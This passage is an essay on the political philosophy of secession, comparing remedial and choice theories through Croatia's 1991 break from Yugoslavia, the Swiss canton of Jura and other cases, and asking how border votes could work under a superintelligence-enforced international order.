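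A world government could last much longer than any empire did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that its constitution might survive for an extremely long time, because it would have no rival states and AI could enforce it. Countries could also use AI to make commitments that would hold even after every party regretted them.

Self-rule can't settle by itself whether Scotland may leave the United Kingdom, because, as with Irish unity, the answer depends on whose votes count.

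### When a region may leave

Philosophers disagree about whether a region needs a grievance before it may secede without its state's consent. Under *remedial* theories, it does. Allen Buchanan, the best-known defender of this view, treats secession, like revolution, as a last resort against serious injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* lists the injustices he has in mind: large-scale violations of basic human rights, unjust annexation, and a state's persistent violation of an agreement to give a group autonomy. A just state is then safe from break-up, so rulers have a reason to behave well. Seymour's *Secession as a Remedial Right* (2007) defends a wider version, in which denying a people self-government inside the state is itself an injustice that can justify leaving.

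On *choice* theories, a region may secede if a majority there wants to, even if the state has treated it well. Harry Beran argues that only consent can make someone a member of a political association, so a state may not keep a territory whose people want to leave. Webb replies that some obligations don't depend on consent, since a parent can't end the duty to care for a child by withdrawing consent. Christopher Wellman relies instead on a group's right to govern itself, and adds that both the new state and what remains of the old one must be able to perform a state's basic functions. A rich region such as Catalonia might meet that condition and still leave poorer Spaniards worse off. *Secession and Political Capacity* agrees with Beran that fairness requires more than meeting it.

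Critics of choice theories fear that states would split into ever smaller pieces. Wellman answers that most small groups couldn't run a state. This is a decent answer today, but a superintelligence could run the courts, hospitals and tax office of a town of 5,000 people. Almost any group could then run a state, and a choice theory would need some other limit, such as a minimum size.

### Croatia and its Serbs

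When Croatia left Yugoslavia in 1991, roughly 12% of its 4.8 million or so people were Serbs. About 93% of those who voted in a referendum that May supported independence, but most Serbs boycotted the vote. Around the town of Knin, where Serbs were a large majority, most wanted to stay in one state with Serbia. Many remembered Croat massacres of Serbs in the Second World War, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Croatia declared independence without committing itself to minority rights.

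Under a choice theory, Croatia may leave Yugoslavia. By the same rule, the Serbs around Knin may leave Croatia, and Croat villages near Knin may then leave the Serbs. Beran accepts that the rule can apply repeatedly. Wellman would first ask whether each piece could function. The Knin region was poor and far from Serbia, and the railway from Zagreb to the coast ran through it, so he might well have rejected the Serbs' secession while accepting Croatia's.

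Under a remedial theory, a group's right to secede can change over time. In May 1991 Croatia's case was fairly weak, because Serbia's leaders had destroyed Kosovo's autonomy but not Croatia's. By November the case was strong, because the Yugoslav army had shelled Dubrovnik and reduced Vukovar to ruins. On this theory Croats gained a clear right to leave only after many of them had died. The Serbs around Knin had lost jobs and their constitutional status as one of Croatia's founding peoples. Buchanan would probably think this justified autonomy within Croatia rather than secession. Seymour's version could justify secession if Croatia refused them autonomy.

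The war killed about 20,000 people. Serb forces drove most Croats out of the Knin region in 1991, and well over 100,000 Serbs fled when Croatia's army retook it in 1995. Lister, a philosopher of law, argues that some leading theories of secession would make such population transfers almost inevitable in practice, although the theories' defenders oppose such transfers. If the local majority decides which state gets the land, each side has a reason to remove people who would vote the other way.

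The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that remedial theories are more plausible where secession is likely to cause large-scale violence, as in Croatia, and choice theories where it isn't, as when Norway left Sweden. If a superintelligence could prevent that violence, more secessions would be like Norway's, which strengthens the case for choice theories. But a system that only kept states from attacking each other would have treated the assault on Vukovar as Yugoslavia's internal affair. To make secession safe, a superintelligence would need the power to stop an army inside its own country, which territorial self-rule is supposed to rule out.

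### Expiry dates, reviews and border votes

An expiry date is the simplest protection against a permanent mistake. Davidson suggests that the American promise not to crush other countries could last only two years, by which time those countries' role in supplying chips might give them leverage again. This would avoid handing power to an AI for good, but the protected countries would be in danger when the promise expired if they hadn't regained that leverage.

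A longer term has the same difficulty. If protection lapses after twenty years, strong states can spend that time preparing to invade. If it continues until every state agrees on a replacement, states that like the present map will never agree. The organisers could avoid both problems by keeping the ban on invasion in force indefinitely but letting a state's power to refuse a border vote expire.

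Reviews at fixed intervals would give the losing side another chance later, though the voter roll would again need an early cutoff date so that governments couldn't gain votes by moving supporters into disputed regions. In Northern Ireland, a British minister must instead call a vote on Irish unity if a majority for it seems likely, and votes must be at least seven years apart. The weakness of this rule is that the minister who judges what seems likely belongs to a government with an interest in the result.

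Switzerland handled an overlapping minority better when it created the canton of Jura. In 1974 voters in seven districts of Bern narrowly chose to form a new canton. The next year three southern districts voted to stay with Bern, and then individual communes along the new border chose their side. The town of Moutier stayed with Bern at first, but voted in 2021 to join Jura and moved in 2026. A series of votes like this would have worked less well in Croatia, because the Serb-majority areas were scattered and far from Serbia. People there also had much more to fear from ending up on the wrong side of a border.

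Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, opposes writing a right to secede into constitutions, because a region could threaten to leave whenever it lost an argument. Buchanan replies that requirements such as supermajorities and waiting periods can make the threat manageable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ethiopia's constitution has both. These requirements didn't prevent the war of 2020–2022 between the federal government and the region of Tigray, in which hundreds of thousands of people probably died.

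Waters, a legal scholar who wants an agreed code for such decisions, treats secession as a form of subsidiarity. He rejects the assumption that a region leaving an EU member must also leave the EU. Under a similar rule here, a new state would keep the superintelligence's protection and owe its people the same minimum rights from its first day. Lister's dissenters would then have less to fear from a border change.

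All these methods need somebody's agreement, and the successful ones had broad support. Bern's own voters approved the procedure for Jura in 1970, and voters across Switzerland approved the new canton in 1978. Canada's Supreme Court has ruled that a clear vote for independence in Quebec would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate, though not to accept whatever terms Quebec demanded. On the island of Bougainville, nearly 98% of voters chose independence from Papua New Guinea in 2019, but the peace agreement that provided for the vote left the final decision to Papua New Guinea's parliament.

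Whoever controls a superintelligence's constitution would have to accept the rule for changing borders by vote, and in practice any state strong enough to stop the project would have to accept it too. If each state could refuse votes on its own territory, the rule would help Scots, since the UK has allowed an independence referendum before, but it would not help Tibetans. If two-thirds of states could order a vote against a state's wishes, few governments would use that power, because many face separatist movements of their own. A worldwide vote of individuals could order one instead, but that would require a worldwide register of voters.

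Governments have the strongest incentive to accept border votes before anyone has built the system, for the same reason that the US and China would have to make their bargain early. A government that fears a stronger neighbour might allow votes in its own regions in return for lasting protection from invasion. China's government would probably refuse, since it has less to fear from its neighbours and would risk losing Tibet and Xinjiang. A code without China could still cover most of the world's disputed borders, unless China blocked the whole project over it.
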